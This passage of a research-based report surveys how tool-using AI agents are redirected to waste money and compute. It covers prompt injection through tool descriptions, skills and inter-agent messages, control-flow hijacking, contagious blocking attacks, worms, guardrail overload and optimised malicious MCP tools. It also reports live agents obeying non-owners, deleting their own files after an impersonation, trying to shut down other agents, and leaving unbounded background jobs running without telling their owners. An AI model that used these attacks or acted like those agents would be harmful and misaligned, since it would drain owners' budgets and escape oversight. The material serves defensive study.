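# How Tool-Using AI Agents Are Redirected to Waste Money, Computing Power and Network Traffic

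## How tool-using agents work, what they cost and who can redirect them

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model selects an action, receives the result and selects the next action. The actions are requests to outside functions, such as a web search, a command on a computer or a query to a paid database. Nearly every turn costs money, and the person paying has usually written only a small part of the text that the model works from. The rest comes from web pages, other companies' software and sometimes other agents. Anyone who supplies that text can try to make the agent use its steps, money or permissions for something its user did not ask for. This is called redirection, and its results range from a few cents' worth of useless text to a rented machine that mines cryptocurrency for a stranger.

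### One task and its bill

Suppose a developer asks an agent why last night's software build failed. The request first goes to the host, the software that runs the agent. The host combines its standing instructions, a description of every available tool and the developer's question into a single input for the model, called the context. It then sends the context to the model's provider, which charges by the token (a short word or a piece of a longer one).

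The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to read the build log. It cannot open the file itself. The host opens it, appends the contents to the conversation as a tool return, and calls the model again with everything so far. This time the model asks for a search on the error message through a paid service. The host runs the search and appends the results, and a third model call produces an explanation with no further tool call in it. With nothing left to carry out, the host stops. In invented but plausible numbers:

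| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call 1: instructions, tool descriptions, question | 3,000 | 100 | |
| Host reads the log (2,000 tokens come back) | | | machine time |
| Model call 2: all of the above plus the log | 5,100 | 100 | |
| Host runs the search (1,500 tokens come back) | | | search fee |
| Model call 3: all of the above plus the results | 6,700 | 300 | |
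| Total | 14,800 | 500 | |

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, a study of attacks on agents' bills, write the model charge for a session as a sum over its calls:

C = Σ (pᵢ · r_in + oᵢ · r_out)

Here pᵢ and oᵢ are the numbers of input and output tokens in call i, and r_in and r_out are the provider's prices per input and output token. If input tokens cost $2 per million and output tokens cost $10 per million, the developer owes about 3.5 cents, plus the search fee and machine time.

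The 2,000-token log accounts for 4,000 of the input tokens because the host sent it to the model twice. In a long session, this resending makes the cost climb steeply. Discounts for recently processed input reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. Inputs have also been getting longer. Zhang and colleagues cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, showing that the average sequence grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 by late 2025.

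The model has no information about the running total unless the host adds it to the context. It picks the next step by what looks useful for the task. Zhang and colleagues call this separation between choosing steps and tracking their cost "local cost blindness". Tokens are only part of the expense. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at the firm Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent may set off extended reasoning, queries to outside services, code execution and new cloud workloads, with retries whenever a step fails. He put the number of hidden operations at "dozens or hundreds".

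### The parts around the model

Most agents reach their tools through a standard connection, most commonly the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes its three roles. Servers offer tools. The host contains the model's side of the application, and each client inside the host maintains a connection with one server. When a server connects, it registers its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The host gives all of these to the model, which chooses tools by reading their descriptions. The protocol does not check what the descriptions contain.

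*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of where defences for MCP should sit, stresses that many servers belong to third parties outside the model provider's control. It treats the host as the last point where a programmer can intervene before a tool acts, because the host has access to the tool's schema, the model's request and the state of the session together. A July 2026 revision of MCP made each request stateless at the protocol level. The host still gathers the conversation and resends it to the model, so the arithmetic in the table does not change.

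A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an agent can do. A user might install one for preparing tax forms or managing a calendar. An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and acts on their reports. Its model receives these reports as text added to its context, much as it receives tool returns.

A language model receives all of these parts as a single sequence of tokens and produces a continuation. Hosts mark which passages come from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But the marks are themselves only tokens in the sequence, and the training does not guarantee that a model will favor the user's words. Shen and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands it should obey. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits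 this weakness by hiding instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows them.

Shen and colleagues' main example involves the code-hosting site GitHub. They report that attackers placed malicious files in public repositories in early 2025; a developer's assistant read one through an MCP tool, and its text steered the assistant into using a second tool to take data out of private repositories. Shen and colleagues class the case as a real-world incident, though their source is a published security advisory. The attack targeted data and did not affect anyone's bill, but an attacker who only wants to keep the agent working could use the same route.

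### Five sources of redirection

An attacker who controls only a text that the agent reads, such as a web page, a shared document or a file in a repository, is in the weakest position. He usually cannot see which agent reads the text or what tools that agent has, and he may get only one try. But he needs no account with the victim and no software on the victim's machine, as long as an agent comes across the text.

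The operator of a tool server has many more ways to redirect an agent. The operator writes the description that the model reads before choosing a tool and the output that it reads afterwards, and can change both after a reviewer has approved them. Each further call also shows the operator that the agent is still complying. The agent must already be allowed to use the server, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker does not need the victim's credentials, access to the victim's files or internal network, sight of the hidden instructions, or any control over the model or its provider. They tested this with malicious servers they built and took the results from the providers' usage counts, so the evidence is experimental and includes no recorded victim.

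They also point out that in many of these attacks, unlike prompt injection as people usually picture it, the agent need not abandon its task. It can still give the user the diagnosis they asked for while doing a lot of work they didn't request. A tool's output can match the expected format, look relevant and break no content rule, and still be padded with thousands of tokens that the user pays to process again and again.

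Users choose to install skills. A skill's instructions go into the agent's context as guidance on how to do a job, and its scripts may run on the user's own machine, so a malicious skill can act with whatever access the host allows it. The attacker has to get somebody to install the skill but doesn't need a stolen password. Zhang and colleagues describe a test of this kind from a study called Clawdrain, in which researchers planted a doctored skill in a realistic installation of the agent program OpenClaw, connected to a real paid model, and token use rose six- to sevenfold.

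Another agent controls its own messages and reports, and whatever it writes to shared memory. An orchestrator requests reports in order to act on them, so a malicious instruction is less conspicuous there than on an unfamiliar web page. The hostile agent needs no access to the orchestrator's host or keys, and it may itself have been redirected by a malicious document whose instruction it passes on. Researchers have measured attacks from other agents less than attacks from tool servers. *From Shield to Target*, which Zhang and colleagues cite on attacks from other agents, treats messages between agents as one delivery route alongside documents, tool outputs and shared memory.

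The malicious customer fits the definition less neatly because he is the user. When a shop puts an agent on its website, the shop pays for the model and the customer types the requests. A customer who has the shopping assistant work through long, irrelevant problems gets what he asked for, even though the work isn't what the operator wanted the agent to do. So in this one case, the agent's work has to be judged against the operator's purpose. The customer needs at most an account, and sometimes only an open chat window.

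In all five cases, the agent spends with its owner's valid keys, so the charges look to any provider like the owner's ordinary spending.

### Thefts, accidents and misbehaviour

Reports of runaway AI bills confuse redirection with other causes, most commonly stolen credentials. A thief who copies the key to a paid model can call the model directly, without an agent, which is called LLMjacking. The owner can end this by cancelling the key. Cancelling a redirected agent's key also stops the agent, but the problem returns with the new key if the same tool server is still connected.

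*Resource Hijacking* (2019), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers the older form of the problem, in which intruders use compromised systems to mine cryptocurrency, sell bandwidth to proxy networks, generate text-message traffic for profit or send spam. Someone who redirects an agent can achieve some of the same ends without breaking in, because the agent already has permission to run commands and open connections.

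Agents can also get stuck without an attacker, for example when a tool keeps failing and the model keeps retrying it. Cohen observes that an attacker and an ordinary loop can exhaust the same budget. An owner therefore cannot tell from the invoice alone which one was responsible, though the tools' outputs might show it if the host kept them. A spending cap works equally well against both, but removing a malicious server does not stop a loop caused by a badly written tool.

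Misbehaviour that the model starts by itself is harder to define. For example, an agent with a difficult calculation might rent ten extra machines, though neither its user nor anything in its context suggested it. No outsider redirected the agent, and tighter permissions would have helped where filtering what it reads would not. A workable test is to search the context for text in which another party asked for the extra work or made it look necessary. The test is inconclusive when an innocent but ambiguous tool result triggered the extra work.

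### From denial of wallet to unbounded consumption

Attacks that run up a victim's bill are older than language models. *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) traces them to "economic denial of sustainability", a 2008 term for attacks that exploit a cloud service's automatic scaling to raise its owner's costs. The newer term, "denial of wallet", came with serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions and the cloud company runs them on demand and charges for the time they run. Amazon's Lambda opened that market in 2014.

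Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, gave the attack its academic definition: deliberate, massive and continual triggering of serverless functions until the usage bills exhaust the victim's finances. They credit a report on serverless risks by OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, with one of the earliest published uses of the phrase. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, a flood of requests takes a website offline. A serverless application instead scales up to meet the flood, and its owner pays for every function that runs. At the time, owners paid in units of 100 milliseconds, commonly for up to five minutes per function.

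An attacker who wants to run up the owner's bill can work slowly. Kelly and colleagues describe "leeches", programs that trigger functions slowly enough to pass for real visitors, and crowds of fake users who register accounts and upload the largest profile pictures the site accepts. The malicious customer is a later form of these fake users. Kelly and colleagues also note that the obvious remedy, limiting running time and request rates, can turn an attack on the owner's money back into an attack on the service, because real customers hit the limits too.

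All of this was theory supported by simulations. In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded attack. Four years later, Dorsett and colleagues still found few detailed reports, which they attributed partly to companies and cloud providers not disclosing attacks.

Zhang and colleagues apply the term to agents by analogy. The victim pays in both cases, but the analogy is weaker for the attacker's effort. Kelly's attacker has to keep sending requests, while a malicious tool server answers requests that the victim's own agent sends repeatedly as it loops.

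OWASP added denial of wallet to the 2025 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of security risks in software built on language models. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* explains that this edition widened an earlier entry on denial of service into "Unbounded Consumption". The entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, covers applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences (an inference is one run of the model). Its examples include denial of wallet, floods of oversized input and the use of a model's answers to copy it. The attacker it describes is nearly always someone sending queries from outside, and none of its scenarios involves a tool server that inflates the bill from within the agent's own loop.

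The current edition, which OWASP (2026) published in early August, keeps the name "unbounded consumption" and moves the entry from tenth place to sixth, as LLM06:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes a passage showing that the wording now focuses more on what the guide calls disproportionately expensive computation, which attackers can trigger at negligible cost to themselves, "whether through crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows". "Manipulated workflows" is the closest the passage comes to describing redirection. Because the category also includes stolen credentials, a count of its incidents will mix thefts with redirected agents unless someone separates them. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the entry now covers agents that turn one request into many operations.

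The higher rank is weak evidence of actual losses. Practitioners' votes made up 75 per cent of the score, and a set of 6,639 classified incidents made up the other 25 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the votes drove this rise. The list also covers the model only as a component of an application. When a model acts with tools and memory, the risk falls under a separate OWASP list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025. The entry on unbounded consumption refers readers to that list.

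Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection came first in the vote for the third edition in a row, but would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect": organisations work so hard to block these attacks that few successes reach the public databases. That may be right, but the counts would look the same if the attacks were rare or if victims failed to recognise them. This last possibility matters more for redirection than for most attacks. A stolen database eventually turns up somewhere, but the owner of an agent that did three times the necessary work sees a larger invoice and may well attribute it to a busy month.

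## How one agent redirects another

When several agents share a job, each works from text written largely by the others. An attacker who gets a sentence into a report that an orchestrator acts on can change what the whole system does next, and may not need to control any of the agents to do it.

### Why an orchestrator acts on what other agents report

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of text that pass between agents. Data is the content the user wanted, such as the text of a web page. Metadata is whatever helps the orchestrator manage the job, including status reports and error messages. The orchestrator needs metadata because nobody can plan every step in advance. If a file is locked, the agent that tried to open it has to report this so that the orchestrator can find another way. Developers use an orchestrator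 instead of a fixed script largely because it can adapt like this.

When an agent reports that a file would not open, the orchestrator's model cannot distinguish a real fault from a sentence the agent copied from an attacker's page. The text does not show who first wrote it or what authority that person had. Authentication, which a later section covers, could confirm that the report came from the agent that read the file, but it would not expose the copied sentence, because that agent did send the report.

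Triedman and colleagues call this a "confused deputy" problem, an old computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on his behalf. Here the deputy is the agent that read the hostile page or file, and it reports the attacker's request as information about the job.

### Control-flow hijacking

The simplest attack that Triedman and colleagues tested begins when a user asks the system to show a file's contents, perhaps those of a saved email attachment. The orchestrator sends the request to an agent that reads files. The file contains what looks like an access error, a claim that the file must be run as a program before it can be opened, and some malicious code. The reading agent reports the error. To get around the error, the orchestrator hands the file to a different agent, which can execute code. The code then opens a connection that lets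 the attacker control the machine.

The attacker controls only a file or a web page, which is the weakest of the five positions described in the previous section. The agent that reads the file cannot run the attacker's code, but its report brings the file to an agent that can.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen in three configurations, one of which used a fixed order of turns instead of an orchestrator that chose the next agent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though only the two OpenAI models worked with Crew AI. For each model and configuration, they combined two phrasings of the user's request with three styles of false error and ran each combination ten times. They altered the code-executing agent to record a success whenever it would have run the attacker's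 code. They ran all the tests in a laboratory and did not attack a live service.

In the main test, a web page led the system to download and run a malicious file. The table compares this attack with three older templates for indirect prompt injection, and with a user who openly asks for the malicious action.

| Configuration | Hijacking by web page | Older injection templates | Direct request by the user |
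|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One orchestrator | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector orchestrator | 64% | no figure | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order of turns | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

The averages in the hijacking column combine rates that range from 2 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100 per cent for GPT-4o-mini in AutoGen with fixed turns. They are best read as approximate, because some don't match the results for individual models. For AutoGen with fixed turns, for example, the published average is 58 per cent, but the four models' rates have an unweighted mean of 76.5 per cent.

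GPT-4o never carried out a user's direct request to open the malicious connection, and it refused outright 72 per cent of the time. But systems built on the same model ran the attacker's file in 58 to 90 per cent of the web-page tests, depending on the configuration. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests evidently gave little protection when the dangerous action was presented as a way around an error.

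The table compares hijacking with ordinary injection, but hijacking is itself a form of indirect prompt injection in the sense used here. The ordinary injections used older, hand-written templates containing open instructions to do something else. The experiment therefore shows that a false error message succeeded where those instructions failed, not that groups of agents resist injection in general.

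The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered. When one web page held both the false error and the code, success rates against AutoGen fell to between 19 and 22 per cent. Rates were higher, at 27 to 36 per cent, when the attack page was delivered as a screenshot, which has no text for a filter to scan.

Some attacks succeeded even though one agent had recognised the danger, because the other agents did not learn of it or did not stop. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told it to execute the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, but the file-reading agent wrote its own version with a note not to execute it, and the executing agent ran it anyway.

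Triedman and colleagues mention that an attacker could use the captured machine for purposes such as cryptocurrency mining and network attacks, but they did not test these. The four models they tested are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Since then, researchers have tested attacks that split the malicious instruction between agents, copy it from agent to agent, or overload the software that checks the agents' actions.

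### An attack in two halves

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that combines a key phrase in the user's request with a template hidden in one remote agent's instructions. The operator may have obtained this agent from an outside supplier and may be unable to inspect it. The phrase and the template are each meant to look harmless. The harmful behaviour appears only when the part of the request containing the phrase reaches the agent with the template.

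The evidence is a simulation. A client agent, which plays the part of the orchestrator, divides the request into segments and sends each to a remote agent. The chance that a segment s goes to the compromised agent a* is

Pr(a* | s) = α · I_acc(s) + ρ · I_acc(s) · I_k(s)

with the result capped at 1. I_acc(s) equals 1 if the segment concerns the user's account and 0 otherwise, and I_k(s) equals 1 if the segment contains the key. α is the ordinary tendency to send account questions to this agent, and ρ is the extra pull of the key. Suppose α is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3. An account question then has a 40 per cent chance of reaching the compromised agent without the key and a 70 per cent chance with it, while a question about flights never gets there.

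Arif and colleagues then searched for the best places to put the key and the template, and the best value of ρ. They estimated success as the probability of reaching the agent multiplied by the probability that the template works once the key arrives. They ran 50 episodes per configuration on three small open models, with agents arranged in a star, a chain or a branching network. Mean success across the models rose from 0.23–0.33 before tuning to 0.60–0.65 after. An attack succeeded if the compromised agent printed an agreed marker, so the tests measured whether the attack would activate but not the damage it would do.

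Two of the assumptions favour the attacker. He controls the user's whole request, which is realistic for a malicious customer but not for an attacker who can only plant a document. He also chooses ρ, although the threat model rules out any change to the routing mechanism. Against a real system he would have to find wording that has the same effect on the dispatcher, and he might fail.

Arif and colleagues also report that the template rarely worked without the key, but in their results after full tuning, the template alone worked in as many as half of the runs. That would make it much easier to catch in testing. Their evidence that filters miss the attack is more convincing. Several versions of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught some of the untuned attacks and far fewer of the tuned ones. These filters check one message at a time, while the attack depends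 on which messages are combined.

A supplier could in principle use the same method to waste a customer's money. The supplier's agent would behave well under review and start making useless paid calls only when a certain phrase appeared. Arif and colleagues did not test this.

### Messages that spread

An instruction can also copy itself from one agent to another. *Breaking Agents* (2024) describes an attack that makes agents more likely to lose track of their task and repeat themselves, a fault that also occurs without an attacker. In the version for several agents, one agent passes the disruption to the agents it communicates with. Because the repeated actions are harmless in themselves, a filter that looks for dangerous actions won't detect them.

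*CORBA* (2025), short for "contagious recursive blocking attacks", gives the idea a formal definition. A blocking message makes an agent produce useless repetition instead of doing its job. A contagious message makes the agent's reply reproduce the message, so that the agents that read the reply receive it as well. Let the attack begin at agent a_b at time t, and let R(a_b) be all the agents that its messages can reach, directly or through others. The attack aims at the following condition:

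for every agent a_r in R(a_b), there is some delay d ≥ 0 such that the response of a_r at time t + d is the attack message itself.

The message takes nine steps to cross a chain of ten agents, but only one step if every agent writes to every other. Only an agent that receives nothing from the affected group, even indirectly, is safe. This is why *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the attack as independent of how the agents are connected. According to the survey, seemingly innocent instructions often trigger this kind of blocking, so it is hard to prevent by training models to refuse harmful requests. The owner pays for every affected agent, so the waste grows with the number of agents and with time.

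Hostile text can spread between agents even when no agent deliberately writes to another. Many agent programs keep a list of pending tasks and check it on a schedule. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this list. An agent reads hostile text in a shared channel and copies or paraphrases it into its task list. At the next scheduled check, the program puts the list into the model's context, with no further action by the attacker. If the agent posts the result of the check to a shared channel, other agents may read it and copy it into their own lists. Deleting the original message would leave all these copies in place.

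Removing the agents that an attacker controls may not stop an attack, because other agents can pass on the attacker's material. *INFA-Guard* (2026) calls these other agents "infected". Compared with a defence aimed at both groups, a defence aimed only at the controlled agents left the success rate 11 per cent higher for attacks through memory and 30 per cent higher for attacks through tools.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) reports the most recent measurements, for attacks that pass between agents through shared files and the agents' own memories. In simulated settings, the attack reached 90 to 100 per cent of agents that ran on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 77 to 97 per cent of those on Kimi-K2.6, and 60 to 80 per cent of those on GPT-5.6 Luna. These models are far newer than the ones Triedman and colleagues used. The attacks differ too much to compare the rates, but these newer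 models are still vulnerable to attacks that pass between agents.

The study uses the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of others that each infected individual infects. Early in a run it was between 1.3 and 2.1, so the infection grew, and it fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. Just over half of the infected agents infected no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69 per cent of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read agent in their run, which suggests that an owner who can monitor only some agents should start with the most widely read ones.

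The aim of this attack was theft. Between 96 and 100 per cent of infected assistants also sent files to an address the attacker controlled. An attacker could spread an instruction to waste calls in the same way, but the results do not measure cost.

### Overloading the guardrail

Many agent systems include a guardrail, a separate check that reads the agent's context before each action and decides whether to allow it. When the guardrail is itself a language model, hostile text can redirect it too. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes text that imitates the structure of a safety analysis. The guardrail treats this structure as part of its task and produces a far longer analysis than the action needs. The attack works even if the guardrail blocks the action, because the owner has already paid for the analysis and the agent has had to wait for it.

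Earlier attacks of this kind gave models irrelevant puzzles or strings of odd characters. Zhou and colleagues tried six of them against a guardrail running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its reasoning grew to at most 1.2 times its normal length. Their own text lengthened it by a factor of 27.7. Across eight models, the factor ranged from about 13 to 63. The baseline was the guardrail's reasoning about a harmless input of similar length. They counted characters, so the factor only approximates the increase in the bill.

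They also attacked a group of agents built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting several agents. Agents often summarise what they pass on, so the attack text had to work even after another agent rewrote it. In the worst case, the guardrail took 148 times as long as normal to respond. The agents shared one guardrail service, so a check that takes minutes delays every check queued behind it, including those for agents that have never read the poisoned document.

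A similar attack can reach agents that never exchange messages. Zhou and colleagues tested this on OpenHands, a coding-agent platform where the same model writes the code and judges the risk. They placed hostile text in a project's README, its introductory file, and the model's reasoning about risk became 25.9 times as long on average. They report that the checks for one task would go from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. This appears to be a projection from the token count rather than a measured time, because it almost exactly equals 138 seconds multiplied by 25.9. The README stays in the repository, so it can affect other developers' agents in later sessions. Once the attacker has found a wording that works, each new variant costs about seven cents to produce.

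These were tests on real agent software, run by the researchers themselves, and not attacks on other people's systems.

### Live agents and people who did not own them

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) let people interact freely with running agents instead of measuring one prepared attack. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents on shared Discord chat servers and were free to make ordinary requests or try to break things. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the agent program mentioned in the previous section. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage and could run commands and use email.

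This live test used an unusually exposed system. In the revised text on the project's website, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which warn against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. They also gave the agents wider permissions than the default settings do. They wanted to find out which failures can happen and did not estimate how often they would happen elsewhere.

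The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless it looked plainly harmful. Two of them, Doug and Mira, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner and who gave no good reason for the requests. Another agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 email records and then the text of nine emails that had nothing to do with him. Shapira and colleagues point out that such requests at least use up the owner's tokens and computing power.

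The agents' identity checks were weak. When a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed that his account number didn't match and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher used the false name in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, Ash accepted him as its owner and deleted its own memory and configuration files at his request. For about six minutes, another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, and it began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy.

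On the project's home page, Shapira and colleagues describe how a user persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" and keep it in an online document that the user could edit. The user later added hostile instructions, and Ash then tried to shut down other agents and passed the altered document on to them. But messages between agents also helped when Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to him and Mira. He warned her, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without anyone telling them to.

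The experiment on wasted resources grew out of a false alarm. An owner shut down one of two agents because he thought they were answering each other endlessly, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop. A non-owner told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, each time with their thoughts and a further question. The agents kept the exchange going and went on to design a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for.

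The published accounts differ on how long this lasted. In their February preprint, Shapira and colleagues reported that it went on for nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens. In the revised text, they report that the agents stopped by themselves after about an hour on 8 February, and they give no token count. A team member had proposed checking every case against the logs while building the website, and the correction probably came from that check, so the shorter time is safer to use.

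Even the larger claim describes a tiny bill. At the prices in the previous section's example, 60,000 input tokens at $2 per million cost 12 cents:

60,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.12

If all 60,000 tokens were output tokens at $10 per million, they would cost 60 cents. It is unclear from the preprint whether the count includes earlier messages that the host resent to the model. If it excludes them, the bill could have been dollars rather than cents, which is still small for more than a week of conversation.

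More seriously, the agents started work with no condition for ending it. A non-owner first asked Ash to check its files until nothing had changed. This request included a stopping point, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked Ash to record the time of each check in a file and watch that same file for signs of neglect. Ash started two background programs with no instruction to stop and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down later. It still left both programs running and offered to build a larger version.

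During the relay, Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. It is unclear from the revised account whether the agents later ended this job. A job like this can cost more than the conversation that led to it. OpenClaw's regular check-ins run every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day. If a forgotten job ran at that rate and sent the model 5,000 input tokens each time, it would cost 48 cents a day at the same prices. Its total cost would pass the 60 cents calculated for the relay by the second day and reach about $175 over a year. The two background programs on Ash's machine might use no tokens, in which case their waste would not appear on the model provider's bill.

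A non-owner asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, and each started a file that grew with every exchange. Neither agent told its owner about the file. She then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The attachments totalled about 100 megabytes, or 0.5 per cent of the 20 gigabytes of storage on an agent's machine, so she probably hit the mail system's own limit.

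## How agents are led into unnecessary tool calls

Ash, one of the agents in the live test, started two background programs with no stopping condition. An outsider can cause similar waste in an agent whose task has a natural end. On each turn, the agent's model decides which tool to use, what to do with the result and whether the job is finished. An attacker who writes part of the model's context can influence all three decisions.

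The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attacked agents they ran themselves, and it includes no recorded victims. In most of the experiments the attacker operates a tool server, and in one the attacker is a customer who also supplies a tool.

### Getting the agent to choose a tool

Because the model picks tools by their unchecked descriptions, the writer of a description can advertise. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A2M*, automated the writing of malicious MCP tools on this basis. The name is short for "attraction to manipulation". The method has two stages because such a tool can fail in two ways: the agent may never call it, or may call it and ignore what comes back. The search looks for the tool t with the highest value of

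P_sel(t) · E_man(t)

P_sel(t) is the probability that the agent calls the tool at least once during a task, and E_man(t) is the average score of the agent's behaviour once it has called the tool.

In the attraction stage, a language model drafts 20 names and descriptions for a given task. It writes four for each of five sales pitches: that the tool is official, urgent, comprehensive, economical or secure. The program runs the agent three times with each draft, using a placeholder as the tool's output, and discards any draft that the agent never chose. The manipulation stage then produces outputs for the best drafts. A second model reads the record of each run and suggests how to make the next version work better, and a third model rewrites the tool, for up to ten rounds. When the aim is to waste money, the score is zero if the agent does not call the tool, and otherwise

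T_in + 5 · T_out

where T_in and T_out are the run's input and output tokens. The factor of five reflects the usual difference in price.

The winning description most often emphasised comprehensiveness, in 31.6 per cent of tasks. Economy came second, at 22.1 per cent, so a tool that wastes resources can attract an agent by being described as economical.

Li and colleagues tested the tools on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 everyday tasks in areas such as office work, finance and travel, with 527 tools on 70 servers. They tuned each tool against one model, GLM-4.6, and then tried it unchanged on four others. They measured the share of tasks in which the agent called the malicious tool, and the cost of a task with that tool divided by its cost with the original tools. For the attack on cost, the results were as follows:

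| Model | Tasks in which the agent called the tool | Cost compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 (used for tuning) | 81.6% | 32.4× |
| Qwen3-Max | 65.7% | 3.1× |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.4% | 3.4× |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | 34.2% | 2.2× |
| GPT-5 | 76.3% | 2.0× |

They also built tools to steal a key, alter a configuration file or make the task fail. Averaged over all four aims, agents using GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool in 93.6 per cent of tasks, and agents using the other models did so in 63.6 per cent. The average cost ratio differed much more, at 32.4 for GLM-4.6 and 2.7 for the other models.

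The tool's ability to attract calls therefore carried over to new models far better than its ability to cause waste. GPT-5 called the tool almost as often as GLM-4.6 did, but its cost only doubled. Agents on GLM-4.6 made an average of 26.9 tool calls per task, while those on Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek and Kimi made between 3.9 and 5.8. That is about as many as they made under cruder attacks, which polished the tool's description and returned a fixed text. An attacker who knows the victim's model and can practise on it has a large advantage. Li and colleagues estimate that tuning the attack this way cost only $3.12 for each combination of task and aim.

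The test favoured the attacker in two ways. First, the tools were tested on the same tasks they had been tuned on, though a separate test suggests that this has little effect on whether agents call them. When descriptions were tuned on ten tasks, agents still called the tools in 74 to 90 per cent of 50 similar requests, depending on the model. Second, in the cost measurement, the malicious tool replaced a legitimate one, so the two did not compete. A malicious tool added to a registry with many others might be called less often.

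Simple screening had little effect. Rewording the descriptions lowered the average rate of calls from 80.7 to 72.5 per cent, but on Qwen3-Max the rate rose. A model used as an auditor flagged 5 per cent of the tools built to waste money. Its instructions listed theft, backdoors and sabotage as signs of malice, but not waste. A stricter control, which treated all tool output as untrusted data and checked later calls against a policy, worked better. On GLM-4.6, it cut the average number of calls from 26.9 to 8.8 and the cost ratio from 32.4 to 9.0.

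Because the agent's context holds every tool's description, a malicious description can also steer the agent to a different, legitimate tool, even if the agent never calls the malicious one. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the A2M team, tested this on 548 cases built from real MCP servers. One part of the malicious description imitates a tool that the user's request would normally call for, and the other part steers the agent to the legitimate tool. A program repeatedly rewrites the second part, using one model to test whether it works and another to test whether it looks malicious.

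The highest success rate was 84.2 per cent, on GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 48.2 per cent for hand-written descriptions on the same model. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, detectors flagged 0.3 per cent of the tools. The Qwen3 models were more vulnerable when they reasoned before acting. On Qwen3-32b, for example, the success rate rose from 28.8 per cent with reasoning off to 69.9 per cent with it on.

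That attack was meant to cause harmful actions, such as overwriting a sensitive file, and nobody measured its effect on the owner's bill. The same method could lead an agent to an expensive paid service. The owner's log would then contain calls to a trusted supplier and none to the malicious server.

### Making each call lead to another

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built tools whose outputs lead an agent into a cycle of calls. They define a cycle as a chain in which a tool's description or output prompts another call, and the agent eventually returns to a tool it has already used.

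One of their cycles resembles careful work. An agent solving a programming problem finds a tool for analysing it. The tool's output directs the agent to a validation tool, which leads in turn to tools for refinement, verification and finishing. The finishing tool's output requires several full passes and sends the agent back to the analysis tool. The waste comes from repeating steps that a careful programmer might take, so a log that shows one call at a time contains nothing very odd.

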